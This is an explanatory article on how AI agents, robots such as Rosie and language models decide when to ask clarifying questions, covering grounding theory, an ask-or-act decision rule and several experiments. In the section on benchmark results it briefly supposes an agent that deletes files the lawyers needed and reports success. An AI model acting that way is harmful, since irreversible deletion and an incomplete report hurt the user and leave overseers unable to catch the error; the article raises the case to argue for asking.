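# Clarifying questions and ambiguous instructions in interactive learners and language models

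## What makes an instruction ambiguous, and when asking is worth it

A clarifying question is one that the recipient of an instruction asks the person who gave it, either to choose between readings of the instruction or to get information it left out. For example, a builder might ask which wall the client meant, or a pharmacist might ask whether the medicine is for an adult or a child. Researchers have tried to give the same ability to robots, office software and, more recently, large language models, the programs behind chat assistants. Many of these models now work as agents, which use tools over many steps to do things such as edit files or search. An agent may do something the user didn't want if it fails to ask when it should (under-asking), and it wastes the user's time if it asks when the instruction was sufficient (over-asking).

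Ambiguous instructions are common because people seldom spell everything out, even when they could. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an experiment in which annotators had to convey a fully specified instruction through a chat window. They conveyed all of it only 34% of the time.

### Four troubles with one instruction

An instruction is ambiguous when it has two or more reasonable readings that call for different actions. Suppose an office manager types "delete the old backups" to an agent with access to the company's file server. "Old" might mean backups past a certain age, or it might mean backups made by the company's previous backup program, some of which are only weeks old. The agent would delete different files under each reading.

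Even if the manager plainly means age, the agent still does not know how old a file must be to count as old, or whether to erase the files for good or move them to a recycle bin. This is underspecification, where an instruction leaves out information the listener needs to carry it out as the speaker wants. Philosophers of language make a similar distinction. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "is an uncle" applies to both a mother's brother and a father's brother, yet it has one meaning, which doesn't specify which parent.

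AI papers use "underspecification" in different ways. *LHAW* (2026), a study of agents on long tasks, reserves the term for requests that nobody can fulfil without the missing information. This is stricter than the definition above, which includes a request the agent could finish by picking a cut-off of ninety days. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026), on question answering, uses the term more broadly, to include ambiguous words and references.

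An unknown word is a different problem. If the manager had written "delete the old GFS backups", an agent that didn't know the abbreviation (grandfather-father-son, a rotation of daily, weekly and monthly copies) would have no interpretation to act on, whereas the earlier instruction gave it too many. A reference manual might be enough to supply the missing meaning.

The last problem is that the speaker may believe something false. The manager may assume that newer backups exist when the nightly job has in fact been failing since March. The instruction is then clear, but carrying it out destroys the only copies. Asking what "old" means would not reveal this, so the agent has to look at the server and report what it finds.

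Many gaps in instructions are harmless. If a manager does not care what order the files go in, any reasonable order will do. *Position* (2026), a paper on natural and formal languages, calls this indifferent underspecification. In other cases, the speaker has a preference, perhaps one never put into words, and expects the listener to infer it from context. The listener cannot distinguish these cases from the instruction alone, since it omits the detail in both.

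*AM-Bench* (2026) compares how agents perform with full task descriptions and with descriptions in which the goal, the context or a constraint is missing or ambiguous. Gaps in the goal cut the rate of completed tasks by 57.2 percentage points, though this drop includes runs that paused to request the information, which may have been the right thing to do. Gaps in the constraints cut completion by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the constraints fell by 73 points. The second pattern is more worrying for our office manager, because an agent that was never told "except the files the lawyers need" will delete everything and report success, so nobody will have a reason to check.

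### Asking, confirming, and doing neither

To settle the ambiguity, the agent could ask a clarifying question, such as "Do you mean backups more than ninety days old, or everything the previous program made?" It could instead use a confirmation, in which it states one interpretation or intended action and waits for the instructor to accept or correct it, such as "I am about to erase the 14 backups from before July. Shall I go ahead?"

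In *Grounding in Communication*, the psychologists Clark and Brennan (1991) quote both kinds of question from recorded English conversations. When Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car, she asks "have a car?" because she has not understood the end of his question. In another exchange, one speaker mentions a young gentleman from the park and the other replies, "Joe Wright you mean?" Barbara needs information before she can go on, while the second listener already has someone in mind and is checking the guess. A confirmation therefore suits a listener who already has a likely interpretation. It can also expose a mistake that the listener does not suspect, so it is useful before a risky action.

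The agent can also act on the most likely reading without asking. It can do this silently, or it can state its assumption ("I removed everything older than ninety days; tell me if you meant something else"). Stating the assumption adds only one line for the manager to read, but it helps only if somebody can still restore the files.

An agent can look up the answer instead of asking, perhaps in a company's written policy on how long to keep backups. This saves the user from answering a question but takes more computation. In the *AM-Bench* comparison, agents with gaps in their context used on average 66,600 more tokens (the units of text that a model processes) than agents with the full description, and succeeded no more often. Locating and comparing candidate sources of data is a plausible cause of the increase.

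An agent can also answer several readings at once. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, tested when people prefer to do this. Their 125 participants imagined, for example, tending a bar where a customer asks what drinks there are. The customer might want a cocktail or a soft drink, and the bar had either two or four of each. When participants could not tell which the customer wanted, they tended to recite the whole list if the menu was short and asked more often if it was long. Covering every reading works for answers because an extra answer takes only a little time to read. It works badly for actions because the agent would have to delete both sets of files to cover both readings of "old".

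When the system has to act, a better version of that option is to do less. LookOut, an experimental assistant that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings, showed the whole week's calendar when it could not work out the day. Its designer, Horvitz, states the general principle in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* that an uncertain system should do a smaller part of the job and do it correctly. An agent on the file server could move only the files that are old on both readings into a holding folder.

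### Enough understanding for the purpose

Whether any of these moves works depends on the common ground between the two sides, meaning what both know and know that they both know. If the manager and the agent discussed a ninety-day limit yesterday, and the agent still has the conversation, "old" needs no explanation today. If the limit is written only in a policy that the agent has read and the manager has not, it is not common ground, and the agent cannot assume she meant it.

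Clark and Brennan use the term "grounding" for the work of building common ground. An utterance that builds or checks common ground, such as a clarifying question or an "uh huh", is a grounding act. In their account, a speaker's utterance counts as a contribution only once the listener accepts it by giving some evidence of having understood. The listener may not have noticed the utterance, may have noticed it without hearing it properly, may have heard the words without grasping what the speaker meant, or may have understood. Silence is weak evidence of understanding, and people ordinarily look for something more positive, such as a nod or an answer that fits.

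Understanding can never be perfect, so the partners aim for the mutual belief that the listener has understood to "a criterion sufficient for current purposes". Clark and Schaefer (1989) used almost the same wording two years earlier in *Contributing to Discourse*. The criterion depends on the purpose. People don't repeat gossip back to check it, but callers to British directory enquiries repeated the number back to the operator more than 70% of the time, because one wrong digit makes a telephone number useless. Two partners can also have different criteria. Clark and Brennan imagine a father who teaches his five-year-old to work a machine and keeps checking that the boy understands long after the boy is satisfied.

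Speakers and listeners also try to minimise their combined work between the start of an utterance and its acceptance. A speaker will therefore often give a rough description and let the listener help repair it, since polishing it alone would take longer. What counts as work depends on the medium; people can easily nod across a table, for example, but not by email. On this view, a manager who gives a terse instruction such as "delete the old backups" is reasonably leaving some of the work to the exchange she expects to follow, and an agent that never asks or checks fails to do its share.

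### The ask-or-act rule

"Sufficient for current purposes" describes what people do. Decision theory supplies a version with numbers in it. Let p be the probability that the likeliest reading is right, G the payoff from acting on that reading if it is right, B the payoff if it is wrong, and c the cost of asking. Acting at once is worth, on average, pG + (1 − p)B. If the answer settles the matter, asking is worth G − c, because the agent then gets the good outcome for certain and has paid for the question. Asking is better when the second quantity exceeds the first, which simplifies to:

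(1 − p)(G − B) > c

Asking is worthwhile when the chance of an error times the damage from it is greater than the burden of asking. The table shows the calculation for the illustrative values p = 0.7, G = 10 and c = 2.

| | Deletion is permanent (B = −20) | Error is easy to undo (B = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of acting at once | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 8.5 |
| Value of asking first | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
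| (1 − p)(G − B) | 0.3 × 30 = 9, above c | 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, below c |
| Better choice | Ask | Act |

The agent is equally unsure in both columns, and only the harm from a mistake differs. Solving the condition for p shows that the agent should act when its confidence exceeds 1 − c/(G − B), which is about 0.93 when deletion is permanent and 0.6 when it is easy to undo. A single threshold, such as "ask whenever confidence is below 0.8", will get one of the two cases wrong. In the 1990s, Horvitz plotted such a threshold for LookOut, a program that chose whether to wait, ask or act based on the probability that the user wanted help and the benefits and harms of each choice.

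The left side of the condition is a special case of the value of information, which is how much the expected outcome improves if a question is answered before acting. In general, an answer resolves only part of the uncertainty. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, therefore have a language model imagine the possible replies to a question, estimate the value of the best action after each reply, average these values, and subtract the value of acting now. The agent acts if no candidate question has a value greater than the penalty for asking it. They set the same penalty per question in two guessing games, with a reward of 1 for naming an animal and 10 for a correct medical diagnosis. In the case they describe, the agent kept asking questions in the medical game for several rounds after a fixed confidence threshold would have stopped it.

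The B = 5 column matters because much computer work can be undone. Suppose the user will notice any mistake and fix it at a cost of k. Then B is G − k, and the condition becomes (1 − p)k > c. With p = 0.7 and c = 2, a repair has to cost more than about 6.7 for asking to be worthwhile. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) accounted for such repairs in a system for answering ambiguous questions. The system asks only if the value of asking, net of costs, exceeds the value of acting, and it also counts later corrections as information. When users could correct a wrong answer, the system asked fewer questions, and its total of questions and corrections was the lowest of the methods compared. However, the users were simulated by language models that held the true intention and replied when prompted. Real people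 overlook mistakes, so for them B is lower than G − k.

People seem to follow the rule roughly. In a second experiment, Tsvilodub and colleagues had participants rate how likely they would be to ask or act after a request such as fetching a pot from a kitchen cabinet, where a wrong guess wastes a moment, or breaking down a door with a sledgehammer, where a wrong guess destroys a door. Participants were more willing to ask when the stakes were high, as the rule predicts, but the effect was small. Uncertainty mattered more. Ratings for asking rose by about 20 points on a 100-point scale as soon as there was any doubt about what the speaker wanted. Further doubt did not raise them again, though willingness to act kept falling. Participants were rating imagined scenes, in which asking had no downside for them, and that alone could explain why a little doubt was enough.

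### Finding the numbers

The arithmetic is easy once somebody supplies the readings and the four quantities. Supplying them is most of the work.

The agent first has to think of the possible readings. Clark and Brennan borrow a joke from the Marx Brothers in which Groucho says he wants Chico to meet Mr. Jones, and Chico asks where he should meet him. Chico has misread Groucho but has no doubts. An agent in his position sets p to 1, so under the rule it acts whatever the stakes. Nobody can list every intention that a sentence might express, so Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have a language model propose a handful (five, in their question-answering tests) and weigh those against the conversation. Any intention the model doesn't propose is left out of the calculation. The manager's false belief about newer backups would probably be left out, because it is not a reading of her words.

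The probability p is hard to estimate even with a good list. Dong and colleagues found that their models' stated probabilities matched their accuracy reasonably well when guessing animals but less well in medical diagnosis, where mistakes are more dangerous. Overestimating p can make an agent act when it should ask. Suppose the agent on the file server believes that p is 0.95 when it is really 0.7, and deletion is permanent. It calculates that acting is worth 8.5 and asking 8, so it deletes the files, but acting is actually worth only 1.

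Deciding whether to ask also means weighing the burden of interrupting the user. Dong and colleagues subtract a fixed penalty for each question, which they describe as a simplification, while Nguyen-Hien and colleagues penalize message length only beyond a word limit. Neither method accounts for Horvitz's point that the same question is more disruptive when the user is busy with something else, or for the embarrassment of an employee who fears that asking will look incompetent. Comparing different kinds of harm is a deeper difficulty. A long answer wastes time and a broken door may be irreversible, and Tsvilodub and colleagues see no obvious common scale for the two. An agent can also behave badly even when its formula includes a penalty for asking. In one of Dong and colleagues' tests, at the highest penalty per question, their agent scored −0.96 while one that never asked scored 0, so theirs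 was presumably overestimating the value of its questions.

Finally, the person has to be able to answer. The office manager can answer if asked whether anyone will need a file from before July, but not if asked whether to "prune the incremental chain". The rule above applies when the answer is certain to settle the matter. If it does so only with probability r, and otherwise leaves the agent where it was, the condition becomes r(1 − p)(G − B) > c. With permanent deletion and the earlier numbers, a one-in-four chance of a useful answer is still enough. If a wrong deletion only wasted the effort (B = 0), the chance would have to exceed two in three. The wording of the question therefore matters most when the stakes are moderate. Dong and colleagues set wording aside by using a prepared stock of closed questions, so their results bear much more on when to ask than on how to word the question.

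## Rosie, a robot that asks when its knowledge runs out

In interactive task learning, a person teaches a machine a new task through live instruction. The lesson covers the goal of the task and often the meaning of the instructor's words, so the learner may have much more to ask about than the office manager's agent did. By 2012, John Laird and his colleagues at the University of Michigan had a working first version of one such learner, a robot called Rosie (Robotic Soar Instructable Entity).

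*Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* (Mohan, Mininger and colleagues, 2025) describes that version of Rosie. The paper first appeared in 2012, and the 2025 date is from an online copy. Rosie had an overhead camera and controlled a robot arm at a table with foam blocks and four places named the stove, the dishwasher, the garbage and the pantry. The instructor typed instructions and could point out a block by clicking on it in the camera picture. Rosie could already pick up blocks, put them down, and measure their colour, size and shape, but it had no words for particular colours, sizes or shapes.

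The instructor and the robot therefore had shared physical grounding, meaning that both could perceive the same objects and see what happened to them. Laird, Mohan and colleagues, in *Characteristics of the Learning Problem in Situated Interactive Task Learning*, argue that this makes common ground easier to build, because either side can point at things and the instructor can watch how the robot acts on each instruction. But much of that common ground still has to be built. Kirk (2019), in *Learning Hierarchical Compositional Task Definitions through Online Situated Interactive Language Instruction*, describes a river-crossing puzzle on a table, where star-shaped blocks stand for actors and cylinders for their managers. The instructor explains that "if a stranded actor is accompanied by another manager, then you lose". The robot sees the same blocks as the instructor, but it cannot tell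 from looking which ones are actors or what "stranded" means.

### How a gap becomes a question

Laird's group built Rosie in Soar, a framework for constructing agents that is also a theory of human thinking. Soar's working memory holds the agent's view of the current situation, such as the objects on the table and the sentence just typed. If-then rules that match what is in this memory propose next steps, compare them and carry out the one selected. When the rules do not settle what to do next, either because the agent lacks the knowledge or because its rules conflict, Soar reaches an impasse and opens a sub-problem. An agent can solve the sub-problem by planning, by searching its long-term memory or, in Rosie's case, by asking the instructor. A mechanism called chunking then stores the result as a new rule, so that the same situation does not cause the same impasse again.

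Mohan, Kirk and Laird (2016), in *A Computational Model for Situated Task Learning with Interactive Instruction*, describe how Rosie handles the command "store the blue cylinder" when it hasn't learned the verb. Rosie looks up "store" in long-term memory, finds nothing, and creates an entry for the verb with a slot for the object to be stored. To act on the command, it also needs the goal, which is how the table should look afterwards. It doesn't have that either, so it asks the instructor, who replies that the cylinder should be in the pantry and the pantry should be closed.

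Rosie can now recognise success but has no rule for achieving it, so it asks what to do next. The instructor tells it to open the pantry. Rosie does so, checks whether it has met the goal, and keeps asking for the next step until the cylinder is behind a closed door. It then recalls the episode, simulates the actions and works out which of them contributed to the goal. Chunking turns that explanation into rules, so the next time Rosie leaves out any unnecessary steps the instructor included and doesn't try to open the pantry if it is already open.

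The impasse determines both when Rosie asks and what it asks about. If Rosie searches for a goal and fails, it asks about the goal. The ask-or-act rule from the previous section requires estimates of probability and cost, which Rosie never makes. The missing estimates hardly matter for an unknown verb, because Rosie has no interpretation to act on and can't reasonably guess. They matter more when several kinds of question would help and some are harder to answer than others.

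### A lesson in Tic-Tac-Toe

Games need more vocabulary than putting blocks away. In *A Demonstration of Interactive Task Learning*, Kirk, Mininger and Laird mention an Othello rule for which Rosie asks for definitions of "clear", "captured" and "occupied". Kirk and Laird's 2019 paper, *Learning Hierarchical Symbolic Representations to Support Interactive Task Learning and Knowledge Transfer*, includes a Tic-Tac-Toe lesson that shows each step in more detail.

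The instructor names the goal "three-in-a-row", and Rosie asks to see it. The instructor arranges the board so that red, Rosie's colour, has won, with red blocks on squares 1, 4, 7 and 9. Rosie then asks for a description and gets "three of the captured locations are in a line". Its parser turns the sentence into a list of conditions that must all hold:

three-in-a-row(x₁, x₂) = locations(x₂) ∧ captured(x₂) ∧ choose-3(x₁, x₂) ∧ line(x₁)

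Here x₂ is a set of squares and x₁ is a group of three squares drawn from it. Rosie tests the conditions against the board, starting with those the others depend on. It can already recognise locations but has no definition of "captured", so it asks for one, and the instructor says that a location below a red block is captured. Rosie immediately applies this to the board and finds that squares 1, 4, 7 and 9 are captured. A built-in function produces the four possible groups of three. "In a line" is also undefined, so Rosie asks about it. The instructor defines it as "linear", a relation Rosie can already test, and only the group 1, 4, 7 is linear. Every condition now holds, and the robot has learned the goal.

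Rosie can use the arrangement of the board to check its own understanding. The instructor has promised that the goal is present, so if Rosie finds no goal on the board, its reading of the sentence must be wrong or incomplete. The instructor doesn't have to guess in advance which words Rosie lacks, because Rosie will find them when it tries to match the sentence to the board. If a definition contains another unknown word, Rosie asks about that word too.

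Rosie can use the finished concept in other games. It can apply "three in a row" to Three Men's Morris, a related board game, without a new lesson. The goal also refers to "captured" by name, so for a version of Tic-Tac-Toe with different pieces, Rosie needs a new definition of only that word.

### When a known word has two meanings

Reusing words eventually produces ambiguity. Rosie may have learned from a block-stacking task that a "clear" location has nothing on top of it, and from the number puzzle KenKen that a "clear" location is unmarked. Then, in Frogs and Toads, a puzzle in which two groups of pieces swap sides, the instructor says that a toad may move onto a clear location to its left. Rosie constructs one reading of the rule for each meaning and tries both on the board. If several words are ambiguous, it tries every combination, so three words with two meanings each would give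 eight readings.

Here the KenKen meaning of "clear" allows two moves and the block-stacking meaning allows one. Rosie asks, "How many actions are present two or one?" The instructor answers that there is one, so Rosie can tell that the block-stacking meaning is correct. Anyone who knows the puzzle can answer by looking at the board, without knowing how the robot represents words.

If both readings allow the same number of moves, Rosie looks for a difference at a lower level. When the instructor taught it how a toad jumps over a frog, both readings allowed the same single jump, but one implied that the board had one clear location and the other implied five, so Rosie asked about the number of clear locations. Sometimes the counts match at every level. This can happen on a Tic-Tac-Toe board where both players have three in a row, if Rosie has learned opposite meanings of "captured" from games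 in which the colours were swapped. Rosie then asks the instructor to set up another example.

However, Rosie asks these questions only when two or more known readings fit the board. If only one fits, Kirk and Laird have the robot adopt it without asking. This is efficient when Rosie already knows the correct meaning. But if Rosie had learned only the KenKen meaning before it met Frogs and Toads, it would find two moves on the board and conclude that it understood the rule, even though the rule read this way lets a toad land on an occupied square. No impasse would occur, so Rosie would not ask. Kirk describes the same danger with "empty", which might mean unmarked in Tic-Tac-Toe and uncovered in Othello.

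Asking for confirmation could catch this error. In a dialogue from Kirk and Laird's *Learning General and Efficient Representations of Novel Games Through Interactive Instruction* (2016), Rosie meets a word from an earlier task and asks, "Does 'clear' mean that it is not below a block?" The instructor only has to say yes. But if Rosie checked every familiar word this way, the checks would take up much of the time saved by reusing words. The 2019 paper includes questions that state a meaning directly in its plans for future work.

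### How quickly the questions fall away

Mohan and colleagues counted the exchanges that Rosie started as it learned nine nouns and adjectives, three prepositions and three actions from a series of commands. Rosie began with none of these words and started 24 exchanges on the first command. The number fell as the commands continued, until Rosie could act on the instructor's command without any further exchange. One command to move a block can thus take a long conversation, but Rosie can use most of what it learns there to carry out later commands.

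The number of examples Rosie needed varied by the kind of word. Colours took one example each on average and sizes 1.5, while shapes took 12.9 and still reached only 96% accuracy. The preposition "near" took 4.67 examples, and "behind" took one. In these tests the examiner showed Rosie an arrangement, asked it a question and corrected any mistake. The figures therefore measure how fast Rosie learned from corrections, and the drop from 24 exchanges is better evidence about its own questions. Both results involve a tiny vocabulary.

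In the much larger game study, Kirk and Laird taught Rosie 40 games and puzzles in 1,000 random orders, with scripts as the instructor, and it learned every game correctly in every order. They measured the number of words needed to teach each game. Killer Sudoku, which shares concepts with Sudoku and KenKen, needed less than a third as many words when taught last as when taught first. Some sliding-tile puzzles needed only 31 words by the end. Frogs and Toads benefited little because the only concept it shared with the other games was "clear", and the word count barely fell for a small set of unrelated games.

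These results come from favourable conditions. The experimenters chose the wording so that no word had two meanings, and the scripts skipped any concept Rosie already knew. The experimenters give three worked examples of conflicting meanings, including the two from Frogs and Toads, but no success rate because, they say, they could not predict Rosie's questions well enough to script the answers. The evidence that Rosie saves words by reusing concepts is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it notices when it shouldn't reuse them.

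A later demonstration tested whether Rosie would stop asking questions in a longer task. In *A Demonstration of Compositional, Hierarchical Interactive Task Learning*, Mininger and Laird (2022) taught Rosie to guard a simulated barracks, which meant inspecting rooms, raising the alarm and patrolling until a relieving officer arrived. Teaching took 17 minutes. Rosie then carried out a 28-minute patrol with some variations. The patrol involved 389 tasks, and Rosie asked no further questions about how to do them. This was a single demonstration, and the simulation identified every object for the robot without error.

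### What the lessons take for granted

Rosie's method depends on reliable perception. When a condition is not met on the board, Rosie treats this as a sign that it has misunderstood a word, so a camera that missed a block could lead it to ask about vocabulary. Laird and colleagues say they keep perception accurate and the surroundings stable enough that Rosie does not have to reason about such errors. The number of objects also has to stay small, because checking every relation among the pieces on a chessboard already takes a lot of computation.

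Rosie also understands only a restricted form of English, and it assumes that every instruction is correct. If an instructor gave the wrong definition of "captured", Rosie would probably ask a question when nothing on the board matched it, but would learn the definition if something did. The scripts in the game study contained no such mistakes, but a teacher new to the task might make many.

Rosie also asks for help when it understands an instruction but can't see the person it needs to find. *Grounding Language for Interactive Task Learning*, by Lindes, Mininger and colleagues, describes a mobile version of the robot that has to deliver a package to Alice, who is out of sight. It picks up the package and says, "I cannot find Alice. Can you help?" The instructor tells it to think of an office for Alice, and it goes there.

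### Letting a language model propose the goal

Even a cooperative instructor may tire of describing where every object in a kitchen belongs, so Kirk, Wray and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Diverse Knowledge Sources for Online One-shot Learning of Novel Tasks*, had the language model GPT-3 suggest the answers first. Their agent, a descendant of Rosie, learned to tidy a simulated office kitchen. It had 35 goals: put away 30 misplaced objects and leave five doors or drawers closed.

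For each new kind of object, the agent writes a prompt with a worked example, the name of the task, the robot's location and the object it sees. GPT-3 completes the text with a goal. The agent then asks the instructor a yes-or-no question about that goal, such as whether a glass in the dish rack should go into the dishwasher. If the instructor says no, the agent proposes the next most probable goal, in this case putting the glass in the cupboard and closing the door. After up to three rejections, it asks the instructor to describe the goal. Once it has a goal, the agent simulates sequences of up to four actions to find one that achieves it.

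| Source of goals and actions | Goals achieved, out of 35 | Instructor's messages | Yes-or-no answers among them | Instructor's words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructor for both | 35 | 76 | 0 | 757 |
| Instructor for goals, search for actions | 35 | 40 | 0 | 603 |
| GPT-3 for goals, unchecked; search for actions | 19 | 14 | 0 | 76 |
| GPT-3 for goals, checked by instructor; search for actions | 35 | 70 | 43 | 360 |

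The agent completed 54.3% of the goals without the instructor's check and 100% with it. Some of the goals GPT-3 proposed were obviously wrong, such as closing a bin that had no lid. Others were wrong but achievable, such as putting empty bottles in the fridge. An agent that relied on impasses alone would not ask about a goal like this, because GPT-3 has already supplied the missing goal. The instructor's yes or no gives the agent another chance to discover that the goal is wrong.

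The model was much better at suggesting how to do things than what to do. In the versions of the experiment where it also proposed actions, its first suggested action was right 96% of the time. When the instructor checked only goals, just 30% of the model's proposals were acceptable, partly because it often followed a wrong goal with a similar one. Most people would pick up a plate in the same way, but where the plate belongs depends on the office and on whether the plate is dirty, which this robot could not see. A more recent model would presumably propose better goals than GPT-3 did, but it still could not tell that a bottle was empty unless the prompt or the robot's sensors supplied that fact.

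The total fell from 757 words to 360, but the saving in effort is harder to judge. Part of the drop came from search, which had already cut the total to 603 words without a language model. Kirk and colleagues say that 37 of the 70 messages in the combined version were fuller instructions, but subtracting the 43 yes-or-no answers in their table leaves 27. About 14 of those must have named the task and its parts, as in the unchecked run. That leaves about 13 goals for the instructor to describe, compared with about 26 with search alone, so GPT-3 seems to have supplied about half of them.

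In exchange, the instructor had to respond to the agent about 56 times, compared with about 26 for search alone. Most of the extra responses were a single word. The exchange is probably worthwhile for someone standing next to the robot for the whole lesson, but less so for someone trying to do other work.

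## A robot that weighs questions by cost, modelled on how people ask

A robot sent to fetch one of several unfamiliar tools has to choose between useful questions, unlike Rosie, which asks about whatever it has just failed to find. The robot could ask "this one?", ask what colour the tool is, or ask for a description. Each question takes a moment of the instructor's time, and some narrow the search much more than others. A group from Tufts University and two US military laboratories studied which questions people ask in this situation, then built a model that chooses its own questions.

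### Twenty-two people play the robot

The first study, *How Should Agents Ask Questions For Situated Learning?* (Gervits, Roque and colleagues, 2021), put people in the robot's place. Each of 22 participants steered a virtual robot around a spacecraft and typed messages to a "commander", an experimenter with a script. The participant had to find six tools among eighteen and put each in the right cabinet, locker or crate. The tools had invented names such as "temporal emitter", so nobody could tell from a name which tool it meant. They varied in colour, shape, size, texture, pattern and the symbol printed on them.

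Both people could see the room on their screens, and the commander could also see the robot's view. They had most of the shared physical grounding that Rosie and its instructor had, but they knew different things. The commander could describe the tools and say where they belonged, while the participant had to search the room for objects that matched. The commander generally gave minimal answers.

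The experimenters varied who took the initiative. For ten participants, the commander announced each task, while the other twelve had to find out for themselves which tools mattered and where they went. The experimenters also varied how detailed the instructions were in the first group. For half the tasks, the commander gave a single high-level instruction, such as "The sonic optimizer goes in the secondary cabinet, shelf A". For the rest, the commander gave low-level steps, such as going to a particular locker and picking up the tool from a particular shelf.

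The participants sent 1,122 messages, of which 760 were questions. Open questions (what, where, which, how) appeared in 49.6% of the messages, yes-or-no questions in 15.3%, and either/or questions in 2.8%. Annotators also recorded what each question was for.

| What the participant wanted | Example | Share of all messages |
|---|---|---|
| A location | "Where is that one?" | 12.3% |
| Teaching | "How do I open lockers?" | 11.2% |
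| A description of the tool | "What color is it?" | 10.9% |
| The goal or next step | "What's next?" | 9.1% |
| Confirmation of a tool by a feature | "The green one?" | 8.9% |
| The tool that a name refers to | "Which one is that?" | 6.1% |
| Confirmation of a tool by its place | "The one on the left?" | 5.9% |
| Confirmation of an action | "Does the block go in the locker?" | 4.0% |
| The name of a tool | "What is the small one called?" | 1.0% |

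Participants asked about colour more than any other feature, although only half of the tool types varied by colour. The open question "What does it look like?" was nearly as common as "What color is it?". Gervits and colleagues advise against copying people's use of open questions too closely, because a robot may not be able to match a free description to what its camera sees. It would do better to ask about a feature it can detect.

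Questions about location were the most common type, but they were often unhelpful. In the group that received instructions, participants who devoted a larger share of their questions to location tended to place fewer tools correctly (a correlation of −0.72). This is probably because the commander generally didn't know where the tools were. But the group had only ten people, and those who were already struggling may have asked about location more often.

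In the second paper on the same dialogues, *Decision-Theoretic Question Generation for Situated Reference Resolution*, Gervits, Kadomatsu and colleagues (2021) report that tasks with high-level instructions took about 42% longer than tasks with low-level ones. Questions made up a larger share of the messages in the high-level tasks (74% against 58%), but participants didn't ask more of them. The share was lower in the low-level tasks because the steps drew replies like "ok", which count as statements. Initiative changed the kind of question more than the number. Participants who had to work out the tasks for themselves asked about goals roughly twice as often (17.8% of their questions against 8.5%) and checked their actions more, but they were no slower and no less accurate.

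The preference for open questions probably depends on how unfamiliar the tools were. Gervits and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier study of people learning a task, in which 81% of the questions were yes-or-no. A person needs some idea of the answer before asking a yes-or-no question such as "the green one?", and the participants in the Gervits study often had none.

### Picking the question that narrows the search most

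The participants needed 1.72 questions on average to work out which object the commander meant. The researchers had expected about three, one for each feature that varied within a type of tool. They then built a model to ask questions as efficiently as the participants did.

The model is a decision network, a diagram that links what an agent is unsure of to the choices open to it and the value of each choice. The uncertain part covers the instruction, the number of objects that might fit it, and what the robot knows about each property of the intended object. The choices are twelve types of question common in the dialogues, nine open and three yes-or-no. A table gives the utility U(a, s) of asking question a when the true state is s. Given its evidence e, the robot asks the question with the highest expected utility:

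best question = the a that maximises Σₛ P(s | e) U(a, s)

After each answer, the robot updates its probabilities and chooses again, until only one object fits.

The researchers set the utilities in two ways. One uses the frequency with which people asked each type of question, and gives no value to asking about a property the robot already knows. The other uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that some of the language-model systems described later also use. If a property has possible values v, with probabilities P(v), an open question about it is worth

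−Σ P(v) log P(v)

A yes-or-no question only reveals whether the object has one particular value. For each value v, the model computes the entropy of the answer, −P(v) log P(v) − (1 − P(v)) log(1 − P(v)), and then averages these entropies, weighting each by P(v).

Suppose the temporal emitter is equally likely to be any of four tools. Two are red and two are blue. Each colour has one large tool and one small one, and all four tools have different symbols. Base-2 logarithms give entropy in bits, where one bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options.

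| First question | Information gained | Tools left, on average |
|---|---|---|
| "Is it the one with the star?" | 0.81 bits | 2.5 |
| "What colour is it?" | 1 bit | 2 |
| "What symbol is on it?" | 2 bits | 1 |

The first question, about a single tool, identifies the right one a quarter of the time and otherwise leaves three. The colour question always leaves two, and a question about size then identifies the right one. Checking the tools one at a time would take 2.25 questions on average, so halving the set saves only a quarter of a question here. With sixteen tools, the average would be about 8.4 questions for checking one at a time and 4 for halving. The best of our four questions is to ask for the symbol, provided the instructor can see or remember it.

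Before choosing, the model also computes the smallest set of properties that tells all the objects apart. In the example this is the symbol alone, so the robot would ignore colour and size.

The model has no separate term for the burden of a question, so it treats all questions as equally burdensome and spares the instructor only by asking fewer. Unlike the ask-or-act rule, it cannot pick up a tool based on a guess, so it decides only which question to ask.

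### How close the model comes to people

Gervits and colleagues tested the model in simulation, where a program always answered its questions correctly. They compared it with a baseline that chose at random among questions about properties it didn't yet know. They also randomly generated new worlds whose objects differed in either three or seven properties.

| Average questions per instruction | Spacecraft | Three varying properties | Seven varying properties |
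|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.72 | – | – |
| Random baseline | 2.75 | 5.09 | 2.66 |
| Model, utilities from human frequencies | 1.75 | 1.91 | 1.96 |
| Model, utilities from entropy | 1.75 | 1.80 | 1.85 |

The model asked about as few questions as the participants did. The random baseline is easy to beat because, in a world with few varying properties, it wastes questions on features that all the objects share. Choosing questions by entropy saved only about a tenth of a question compared with copying how often people asked each kind, even in worlds unlike the spacecraft. Gervits and colleagues attribute this small difference to the step that finds the smallest useful set of properties, which had already removed most of the bad questions. That step assumes the robot identifies every object and its properties correctly, which it won't always do with a real camera.

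Accuracy is harder to compare because the model and the human participants had different tasks. The model identified the right object every time, but it could hardly fail, because the answers it received were always true and it kept asking until one object remained. The participants placed 77.3% of the tools correctly, which also required finding the right container and sometimes learning how to open it.

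The model also asked far fewer yes-or-no questions than people did. This may be because the model starts by treating all the possibilities as equally likely, whereas a person may have a favourite from the start. Suppose the robot in the four-tool example is already 80% sure that the tool with the star is the right one, and the other three are equally likely. "Is it the one with the star?" is then worth 0.72 bits and the colour question only 0.57, which reverses their earlier order, though the symbol question is still worth more than either. People may also care about how easy a question is to answer, which the model leaves out.

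### Different questions for different failures

Both studies concern a listener who has read the words but can't tell what they refer to, though conversations also break down in other ways. Purver, Ginzburg and Healey, in *On the Means for Clarification in Dialogue*, searched about 150,000 words of recorded English conversation for clarification requests, which made up just under 3% of the sentences. Stock phrases like "Pardon?" and "Eh?" accounted for 30.7% of the requests, and in most of these the listener wanted to hear the words again. A more specific question, such as "Who?" in reply to "she's taken", works better when the listener heard the words but doesn't know who or what they refer to.

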